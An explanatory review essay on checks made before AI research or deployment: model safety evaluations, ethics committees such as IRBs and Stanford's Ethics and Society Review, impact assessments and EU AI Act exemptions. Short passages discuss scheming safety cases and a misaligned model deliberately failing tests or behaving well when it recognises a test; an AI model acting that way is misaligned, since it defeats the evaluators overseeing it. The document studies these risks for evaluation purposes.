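# Review of AI research and deployment before the fact: what safety evaluations, ethics reviews and impact assessments can and cannot check

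## What review in advance means, and when it happens

Ex ante review of artificial intelligence (AI) is a check made before a project starts, a paper is published or a system goes into use, whose result can influence the decision to proceed. Most of it takes one of three forms. A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, to inform a decision about developing or releasing it. In an ethics review, a panel judges whether and how a research project may go ahead. An impact assessment is a structured forecast of how a system or project will affect people, rights or society. One type of impact assessment examines whether a project makes violent conflict more or less likely.

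Ethics reviews, safety evaluations and impact assessments come from different fields. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025), in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, note that research ethics committees have mostly judged medical projects and studies with human participants. Safety testing of general-purpose models is much newer. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, report that concern rose after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and that 16 large developers agreed to publish safety frameworks for their models following government summits in the UK and South Korea. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, drew up an impact assessment template for public bodies in Britain. Each practice covers something different and happens at a different time, and a project can pass one without undergoing the others.

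### Before the fact and after it

Ex post accountability means answering to a court, a regulator or the public for harm that has already happened. A hospital that asks an ethics committee for permission to run a trial goes through ex ante review. If the trial injures patients and they sue, the hospital faces ex post accountability.

Not everyone distinguishes the two terms. Leslie calls what a project team does before launch "anticipatory accountability", or ex ante, and what it does afterwards "remedial accountability", or ex post. He says teams should prioritise the anticipatory kind and treat the remedial kind as a "necessary fallback".

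*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability more narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The paper is about the institutions of the European Union (EU), but its definition applies well elsewhere. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court or an audit office, or a single person such as a manager or a journalist. Consequences include fines, disciplinary measures, bad publicity and a veto, where the forum blocks or amends the actor's decision. Publishing information does not meet the definition, because no particular body has to read it, question it or act on it.

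Bovens calls accountability retrospective by nature, but he also describes ministers who must justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they leave for a meeting in Brussels, and who may have to change it if the committee is not convinced. He cites Denmark's parliament as an active example. This is in effect advance review. It seems clearest to keep "accountability" for what happens after the fact, and to use Bovens's relation to test both accountability and advance review.

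An ethics committee that can refuse permission easily meets Bovens's test for accountability, because the researcher explains the project, the committee asks questions, and a poor answer can end the project. A company that tests its own model and posts the results has supplied useful information, but it is accountable only if some person or body outside the product team can demand better evidence or delay the launch. Bovens would class a flat legal ban as control, because it steers conduct without asking anybody to explain anything.

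He also names the "problem of many hands" as a difficulty for accountability after the fact. Many people take part in a large organisation's decisions, and outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. Leslie sees the same problem in AI projects, where managers, engineers, data suppliers, policy experts and the staff who run the finished system all have a part in the result. Review in advance partly addresses this by requiring somebody to sign the application.

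### Six points at which an AI project can meet a review

In an invented case, a university and a software company build a model that predicts civil unrest from public social-media posts. It gives each city a weekly probability of protests or riots, and the partners plan to sell it to governments. The case is useful because the project would either undergo or fall outside nearly every kind of review.

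A project to forecast unrest begins when somebody, perhaps a professor or a product manager, decides it is worth doing. This is a choice of research direction, meaning what to study or build rather than how. The partners need nobody's permission to make that choice, and some critics complain that later reviewers treat it as fixed.

The next opportunity for review is at the funding stage. *ESR* (2021) describes Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review board, which works with researchers on the possible harms of their proposals. Applicants to a major AI grant programme at the university cannot receive their grant until they have completed this process. The EU's Ethics Appraisal Scheme has a chapter on AI, but Aucouturier and Grinbaum observe that it offers no guidance on how to judge applicants' answers. The software company could avoid funding review by paying for the unrest model out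 of its own revenue, since there would be no grant to withhold.

At the design stage, the team decides which posts to collect, how to store them and what to count as unrest. If the work involves human subjects, a US university will usually send it to an institutional review board (IRB), the American form of ethics committee. The researchers submit a description of the project, an assessment of its risks and a plan for reducing them. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) says that IRBs focus on direct effects on the people studied and are much less concerned with what others later do with the results. For the unrest model, an IRB might ask about the privacy of people whose posts the team collects. Marchers who meet riot police because of a forecast are not research subjects, so the review would probably not cover the harm to them. Aucouturier and Grinbaum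 also consider a single check at the outset often inadequate for AI, since many ethical problems become visible only as a project develops.

Publication review begins when the university team submits a paper. The big machine-learning conferences now ask authors for ethics statements or checklists, and reviewers can flag a submission for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) count 107 flagged submissions at one of these conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. They also stress that this review comes late, because by the time reviewers see a paper, the researchers have usually chosen the problem, collected the data, built the system and finished most of the experiments.

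Internal use, also called internal deployment, is easy to overlook. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, uses the term for any case where a developer makes a model or system available inside its own organisation, temporarily or permanently. For example, the company's analysts might start running the unrest model on live posts to write their own briefings, months before any sale. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public could use it. Researchers worry most about AI that helps to design and train its successors, because an error or a loss of control could then spread before any outsider had seen the model. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their most advanced models.

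The last point for review is release, which here means the sale to a government. Two traditions of safety work meet at this stage, which McDermid and colleagues call upstream and downstream. Upstream work tests a model's general capabilities, such as whether it could help someone make a bioweapon, and developers do most of it themselves. Downstream work, which comes from aircraft and medical device engineering, examines a system in the place where people will use it. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home could injure a frail resident with its grip, while one in a factory could injure a maintenance worker who steps close before anyone has switched it off. An upstream test of the unrest model would measure what it can predict, and a downstream analysis would examine what a particular interior ministry is likely to do with a forecast of 80%.

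The order of these reviews varies. A company may use a model internally long before it publishes anything, and much commercial work never goes to a conference or grant panel. Still, it is fairly clear when each review usually happens.

| | Safety evaluation | Ethics review | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object examined** | A model | A project | A use in a setting |
| **Who conducts it** | Mostly the developer, sometimes outside testers | A panel at a university, funder or conference | The project team or the body that will use the system |
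| **Choice of direction** | None | Rare | Rare |
| **Funding** | None | At a few funders | Rare |
| **Project design** | Rare | Usual for studies of people | A first assessment, in some public-sector guidance |
| **Publication** | Rare | Usual at the big AI conferences | Short statements by authors |
| **Internal use** | At some developers | Rare | Rare |
| **Release** | Usual at the leading developers | Rare | Before launch, in some public-sector guidance |

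Few reviews examine the choice of what to work on. Nobody seems to have counted them, so this claim rests on how the known schemes work and on Nishi and colleagues' observation that conference review comes late. Such reviews are rare partly because, when someone is still deciding on a direction, evaluators have no model to test, ethics committees have no protocol to read and impact assessors have no setting in which to look for affected people.

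The first of three assessments in Leslie's template is the closest to an exception. The team carries it out while formulating the problem, to decide whether the project is ethically permissible at all. If the team expects significant effects, it should open the assessment to public comment. It then revisits the assessment before launch and at intervals once the system is running. This is almost a review of the direction, but the people who want to build the project also judge it, so by Bovens's test they are both actor and forum, and the public can comment on the project but cannot refuse it.

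### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Two paragraphs of its Article 2 mostly keep it from imposing a legal duty to review research early.

Article 2(6) exempts any AI system or model, along with its output, that someone has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing or development work on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Other EU law still governs that work. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, replacing paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and adding a paragraph 13. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows paragraphs 6 and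 8 unchanged.

The legislators explained the research exemption in Recital 25, which the AI Act Explorer website reproduces. They wanted to support innovation, respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research. The Act's duties apply again once a system developed through research reaches the market or enters service, and using an ordinary AI system for research does not by itself exempt it from the Act. Under the recital, researchers should also follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but a recital guides interpretation and does not create duties itself.

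The Act starts to apply near the end of a project. A system is on the market when a provider first supplies it in the EU in the course of business, for payment or free. It enters service when a provider supplies it directly to a user for first use, or takes it up "for own use in the Union", for its intended purpose. The phrase "for own use" is one of the better arguments that the Act covers models a company keeps to itself, and the two research exemptions are the main arguments against. Pistillo treats the question as open, but he reads the Act as covering internal use unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research. On his reading, work before internal use stays outside the Act. In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission acknowledged that people needed guidance on how the research exemptions work in practice and promised to prioritize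 it. It does not appear to have published any so far.

Article 2(6) probably would not exempt the invented partners' model, because they mean to sell it and research is not its sole purpose. Article 2(8) would exclude their years of collecting posts and training the model, even though the goal was commercial from the start, because Recital 25 extends the exclusion to product-oriented research. A trial in which a European police force acted on live forecasts would probably count as real-world testing, which Article 2(8) does not exclude. A sale to the same force for keeping public order would bring the system within the Act. But Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act would not apply to a sale to an intelligence service that wanted the forecasts only for national security.

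## The case for testing AI models before release

Safety evaluations cannot start until there is a model to test, and their supporters see this as an advantage. Testers examine the model itself rather than a plan or forecast, so they can find abilities that nobody meant to give it.

Other people can also repeat a test. If a company reports that its model failed to break into a practice network, a government institute or an independent tester with the same access can set the same task to check the result. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, want companies to give government agencies access to models without their safeguards, so the agencies can run their own evaluations.

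A developer can also announce in advance how it will respond to a test result. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent testing organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve developers that have done this. Their common elements include capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. A company that sets its threshold before seeing the results will find it harder to explain away an inconvenient result. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits these voluntary policies with laying a foundation for laws, including California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU AI Act.

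### From a threat to a decision

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff start by working out how a model could lead to severe harm. They write specific scenarios, which might include criminals using the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The scenarios fall into four areas. Three concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of what people believe and do. The fourth covers AI that speeds up AI research and AI that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

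For each area they then set a capability threshold, which Google calls a Critical Capability Level. It is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the level if it helps attackers enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition contains no number, so someone has to judge which test scores meet it.

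Testers cannot stage a real attack on a hospital, so they choose proxy tasks, such as finding flaws in practice software, and have to assume that these resemble the threat. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a model which answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set. That score may not predict how well the model would handle the problems in a real attack, which do not come from a standard set.

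The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out a model's full ability. They may rewrite the prompts, allow more computing time, supply tools such as a code debugger, or train the model further on similar tasks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. Extra attempts alone can make a large difference, since a model that solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20.

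Testers then score the results and compare them with the threshold. Google uses a lower "alert threshold" for this comparison, to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. Staff may combine test scores with expert opinion and other information to decide whether a model has reached the alert threshold. If it has, they assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response, which usually includes tighter security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and verifying who its users are.

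Finally, staff test the safeguards, and an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company can release the model, delay it or restrict it to certain users. In September 2026 Google gave only a limited group access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Crossing a threshold therefore does not automatically stop a release. Google's decision-makers may consider how widely they plan to release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and whether a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Considering rivals makes some sense, because another model adds little risk if the same danger is already widely available. But it also allows one company's carelessness to lower the standard for the others.

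### How three developers' policies differ

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model is rated High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. The framework calls for safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time, because of its cybersecurity skills. The company had already announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

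Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. According to GovAI, the first version of its policy paired each capability level with required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps four thresholds, but at each one it calls for "a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry and does not promise to meet it if others do not. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still commits to delay, as needed, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

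Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it weighs its models' abilities and safeguards together. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision. The company must get an outside review if the trust that helps oversee it asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. By Bovens's test, Anthropic is still mostly answering to itself, because outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot block a release.

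| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version** | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| **Dangers with thresholds** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI that improves itself | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
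| **What a threshold calls for** | Safeguards and a written safety argument before release | Safeguards before release, and at Critical during development too | A strong argument that catastrophe is not significantly more likely |

Anthropic's policy change weakens part of the case for testing. Readers of the early policy could tell roughly which result would lead to a pause. Anthropic now says it cannot specify far in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the public now gets a fuller account of the company's reasoning than a pass mark would give.

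### Ability, tendency and safeguards

A test of ability shows whether a model can do something dangerous when testers push it to. A test of tendency shows how it behaves when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it lies to a user to finish a task. A test of safeguards shows whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop someone trying to misuse it. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) divides its tests in roughly this way, into dual-use capabilities, concerning propensities and abuse potential. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses capabilities, misuse safeguards and alignment separately.

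Testers who mistake a model's refusals for a lack of ability can wrongly conclude that it is safe. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents will score low on a test of chemical weapons knowledge even if it knows the answers, and a thief with the weights could train the refusals away. Testers therefore need to measure ability before the developer adds safeguards, then test again with the safeguards on. Bowen and colleagues found that most companies reported only one of the two results. In their own tests, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, had highly dangerous capabilities and complied with many harmful requests.

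A safeguard that works in a test also has to run on the live service. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Safety cases

Showing that a system is safe takes an argument as well as test scores. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already write safety cases. A safety case makes a main claim, perhaps that a model cannot cause severe harm when staff use it inside the company. It supports this claim with narrower ones, which rest on evidence that includes test results.

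*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of argument that a model is safe, based on inability, control and alignment. A developer arguing from inability claims that the model could not cause a given harm, and relies mainly on tests of what the model can do. A developer arguing from control accepts that the model could cause the harm but claims that safeguards would prevent it, and so needs tests of those safeguards. A developer arguing from alignment claims that the model would not try to cause the harm, and needs evidence about how it tends to behave.

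Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an inability case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It then used tests on proxy tasks to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these. The tests support the claim about Gemini's abilities, but they provide no evidence that severe harm requires stealth.

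*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months and found counterexamples to the claim that a model needs stealth to do serious damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, and a model with access to similar systems might do comparable damage without hiding its actions.

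The reviewers also complained that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and they could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model. They still praised the case as unusually explicit. They found the weakness because DeepMind had written down its assumptions, and the same weakness would be hard to find in a table of test scores.

### Why success proves more than failure

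A model that does something dangerous in a test clearly has the ability, but one that doesn't may still have it, because the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart base much of their criticism on this asymmetry. They argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out all of them.

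An older but still good example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests that included buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data to an area of memory than it can hold. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A company that flagged models scoring above 50% would have cleared GPT-4 Turbo on the original test and flagged it on the later one.

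How much reassurance a test provides when it does not find an ability depends on how reliably it would find that ability if the model had it. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain ability. If the test would find the ability nine times out of ten where it exists, not finding it cuts that chance to about 9%. If the test would find it only three times out of ten, the chance falls only to 41%. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers do not know how often their test would find an ability that exists.

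Failing to elicit a model's ability is less serious for human misuse, because attackers have to elicit it too, and testers only need to be better at this than attackers. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, particularly against amateurs, if testers can use a version of the model without safety training and attackers cannot steal the weights. They think 2024 evaluations fell well short of that standard. Harm from a misaligned model is harder to rule out, because the model might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit, fail a test on purpose, or behave well because it recognised the test. Testers will also not look for dangers they have not thought of.

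### What a clean result leaves open

When testers examine a model's safeguards and tendencies, they usually want to know how often something goes wrong. A model with a perfect score can still fail many times once millions of people use it.

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance of getting n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance at 5%:

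(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np is about 3, and p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound, because any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such test runs. For a model used 10 million times a day, the bound works out as follows.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
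|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

So a model could pass all 10,000 trials and still fail 3,000 times a day, though the true number could be far lower, or zero. If the testers had seen one failure in 10,000 trials, the upper bound would rise to about 4,700 a day. Whether this matters depends on the kind of failure, since a company could tolerate 3,000 rude answers a day, but even one set of working instructions for a pathogen might be unacceptable.

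The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers write 100 prompts and run each one 100 times, they have 10,000 trials but only 100 different situations. For the next unfamiliar prompt, the relevant n may be closer to 100, which gives an upper bound of 3%. Attackers can make failures more common than the tests suggest, because they search for prompts that work and can share them.

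### Margins, effort and repetition

Defenders of testing can accept most of these points and still answer that good practice allows for them. If a company acts while a model is still well below the critical level, it can somewhat underestimate the model's capabilities without disaster. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, and Google continued to apply safeguards, according to an excerpt from Google's model card on the website ConductAtlas.

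A margin only helps if warning signs appear early enough. Companies look for precursors, which are simpler abilities they expect to see before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that a dangerous ability could follow its precursor before the next scheduled test, or that a single improvement could produce both at once. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for its margin. That would help with rapid progress, but not with abilities that appear together. Google may also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

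Stronger elicitation is probably the best reply to the GPT-4 Turbo example, since better tools did reveal the ability. Further training can also bring out skills that a model is hiding, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this requires examples to train on, and nobody has examples of skills beyond any human's. Google doubts that any outsider will try much harder than it does to speed up AI research with its models, so it can look for evidence of that ability in its own rate of progress.

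Companies can also repeat their tests. Google checks successive versions of a model for meaningful new abilities and learns from monitoring after release. But a test loses its value once models do too well on it. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests of AI research have begun to "saturate", so they no longer register improvements. Anthropic still does not believe AI has doubled the speed of its research, but it is less confident of this than it was.

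The case for testing before release seems strongest when a model is well below a danger threshold and the concern is human misuse. With that wide a margin, if skilled testers can't get the model to do something dangerous, that is fairly good evidence that it lacks the capability. As models approach or pass the threshold, developers can no longer argue that the model is incapable and have to rely on safeguards. Even if the safeguards hold in all n trials, the test can only show with 95% confidence that their failure rate is below about 3/n.

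### Testing the unrest model

Almost none of this would apply to the invented unrest model, which cannot help anybody make a weapon or break into a network, does not talk to the public, and does no AI research. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* lists "democratic degradation" among the harms AI could do to society, but Google concentrated on the areas its experts considered least remote. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves even political persuasion to other company policies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk under the framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Governments have long tried to anticipate protests, so the unrest model might well fail the novelty criterion. If the partners had built it on a large developer's general model, that model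 would have gone through safety tests for other dangers.

The partners could follow the same procedure, starting with a list of ways a buyer might misuse the forecasts. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Some tests would still be worth running. The partners could hold back a year of data and check whether unrest followed about 80% of the forecasts that gave it an 80% chance. They could plant fake posts in a copy of the data to see whether a small group could push up a city's score. They could also count false alarms. Suppose the model covers 1,000 cities and 10 of them have a riot in a given week. If it catches nine of the riots and wrongly flags 5% of the quiet cities, it will raise nearly 60 alerts. About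 50 of those will be false, so a ministry that sent riot police after every alert would mostly be sending them to peaceful cities.

But the partners could not learn from these tests what a ministry would do with a correct forecast. It might send mediators, or it might arrest the organisers before the march. The ministry's response would also affect how accurate the model looked, since a forecast would seem wrong if arrests prevented the protest and right if the police provoked a riot. A capability threshold would not help much either. If a model is good at designing pathogens, its developer has an obvious reason to hold it back. But accurate forecasts of unrest are equally useful to a city deciding where to put first-aid posts and to a government deciding whom to arrest, so the partners could not tell from the score whether to sell.

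## The case for ethics review of research projects

An ethics committee could review the plan for the unrest model before the team collected any posts. It could ask whether anyone should sell the model's forecasts, why the team needs people's names, whom a wrong forecast would hurt, and whether a less intrusive design would do. Nobody can answer these questions by testing a finished model.

Researchers can also change a plan more easily than finished work. One scientist who went through Stanford's Ethics and Society Review told the *ESR* interviewers that the panel's concerns might have changed the project, but they were about data collection, which was already over. The conference ethics flags that Nishi and colleagues counted come even later in a project.

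The other argument for ethics review is that it uses human judgement. A safety tester needs a task, a score and usually a threshold, but a committee member can object to a plan to lie to bereaved people just from reading it.

### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. The study ended in 1972, after journalists exposed it. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required review boards at institutions that took federal health research money. The act also set up a commission to work out ethical principles.

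The commission's Belmont Report (1979) named three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to let people decide for themselves whether to take part. Beneficence requires them to limit harm and increase benefit, and justice requires them to share the burdens and benefits of research fairly. In 1991 federal departments adopted the Common Rule, a shared set of regulations based on these principles. The rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts or supports (HHS, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2021). It therefore mostly doesn't apply to a software company that pays for its own research, unless the company is testing something like a medical device.

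### What an IRB checks

An IRB first has to decide whether a project falls under its oversight, and MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) sets out the steps. The project must be research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to produce generalizable knowledge, so a hospital's work only to improve its own procedures usually doesn't qualify. The project must also involve human subjects, meaning living people about whom the researcher obtains data by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses.

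Some research on human subjects is exempt, including many studies that reuse existing data. For the rest, the board asks whether the risk is more than minimal, meaning greater than the risks of daily life or a routine medical examination. If it is, the full board has to review the study. Otherwise, one or a few members may review it more quickly.

The board's main checks follow the Belmont principles:

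- **Consent.** Subjects must learn what will happen to them, what the risks are, and that they can refuse or leave. A board can waive this if the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise, which is how some psychologists are able to deceive their subjects.
- **Risk against benefit.** Researchers must minimise the risks to subjects. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce.
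- **Selection of subjects.** Researchers may not place the risks on prisoners, poor people or hospital patients just because they are easy to reach.

The Tuskegee study would have failed all of these checks. The men did not know what was happening to them, they gained nothing that could justify going without treatment, and the doctors picked a group with little power to object.

Ethics review can catch problems in AI research that testing would miss. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on old patient records. Testers could measure how often it detects a tumour, but they would not learn from the score that the patients had agreed to a different use of their data. The MRCT Center tells review boards to ask about consent at the earliest stage of development, and whether combining datasets would let someone identify patients whose names have been removed.

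### The rule against weighing long-range effects

The Common Rule limits what a board can count as a risk. When a board weighs a study's risks and benefits, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2) requires it to disregard the "possible long-range effects" of putting the findings to use, such as effects on public policy.

The rule has a sensible basis, since almost any research could eventually harm somebody, and a board free to speculate could block a study because its members disliked where the findings might lead. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* concedes that worry about overreach is reasonable, but its organisers think it is inappropriate to ignore risks to society altogether. They report that boards generally read the rule as an instruction to decline questions about those risks.

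The rule also makes the weighing lopsided, because a board may count the importance of the expected knowledge in a project's favour but may not count the harm people could later do with that knowledge against it. For the unrest model, a board could count a better understanding of how riots start as a benefit but, as boards usually read the rule, could not count arrests that a ministry made using the forecasts as a risk.

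Much AI research never reaches this weighing. The definition of a human subject refers to private information, and a post that anyone can read is usually not private. The regulations also exempt much secondary research on publicly available data. Some boards, including Stanford's, go further and treat a study of an algorithm as not being about people, even if the training data came from people's behaviour. The rule on long-range effects is therefore only one of several reasons an IRB might not discuss how a model will affect the public.

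Other countries have similar gaps. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, drew on workshops with 42 members of research institutions and eight expert interviews. It found that ethics committees traditionally look only at how researchers treat their subjects. It lists image-recognition studies that claimed to identify criminals or gay people from pictures and still passed institutional review. Many committee members are unpaid volunteers with little training in AI, and company committees often keep their decisions secret. The argument from human judgement therefore holds only where the committee has people who understand the project and time to read it.

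Some institutions have broadened what ethics review covers without waiting for a new law. Microsoft's research division set up a programme in 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies as well as individuals. Stanford has published much more than Microsoft about how its own version works.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to review research for harms that its institutional review board (IRB) does not consider. The ESR has no legal authority, only the power to hold up grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

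Applicants submit a statement, usually about a page long, with their grant proposal. The first part describes the project's risks to society as a whole, to particular groups within it, and to the rest of the world. The second part sets out principles that anyone in the applicants' field should follow to reduce those risks, and the design decisions that put the principles into practice. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

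HAI first judges scientific merit and sends the ethics panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each proposal, including one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. The first panels included anthropologists, computer scientists, philosophers and medical researchers. Each reader writes comments and rates their concern from 1 to 5, but the applicants do not see the rating. The panel then meets to discuss the proposals that worry its members most.

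The panel clears some proposals at once and asks the other applicants to respond. These applicants email or meet with the chairs until the two sides agree on a plan or the chairs conclude that no acceptable plan exists. The panel then makes a recommendation and HAI releases the money. HAI keeps the final say, so it could in principle fund a project the panel opposed.

One of the larger proposals was for AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, which students the data would represent, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present, testing it with diverse groups, and working with experts on educational equality. The panel's questions were useful at this stage because the team could still choose what to reward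 the system for.

The panel got less from a team that wanted to measure stress at work. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers might use the technology to watch staff, but the team's answers dealt mainly with protecting data during the study. After discussion with the panel, the researchers promised to explain the privacy features of their design in every paper. The panel accepted this as appropriate to the level of risk, though an employer could easily ignore the papers.

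In its first year the ESR reviewed six large proposals and 35 proposals for smaller "seed" grants. It sent all the large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%) back to the researchers at least once, and eventually supported all 41. Panel members raised ethical issues that the applicants had not mentioned in 26 of the 35 seed proposals. This count is probably the best evidence in the evaluation, because it comes from the written comments and doesn't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill.

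Of the researchers surveyed, 58% felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and this is the figure people quote more often. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 seed projects answered, and Stanford University's 95% confidence interval is 37% to 77%. The answers are self-reports, with no measure of what the researchers would have done without the review. A few said they had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review, so the sample may lean towards people who already favoured ethics review.

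The interviews suggest a smaller effect on design. Of 16 researchers, four named a specific change they had made, and two of those described major changes. One engineering team was considering redesigning its whole study of "smart" buildings around privacy. Six more expected the review to shape work that had barely started, and five did not think it had changed their design.

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the US National Science Foundation. Bias came up as a risk in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, and worsening inequality in 60%. These percentages cover only the risks people raised, so we can't tell from them how many projects changed.

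The letter's best example is a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that somebody could use it to find poisons. They promised to monitor its use, and the panel encouraged them to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the ESR. ESR staff then began developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

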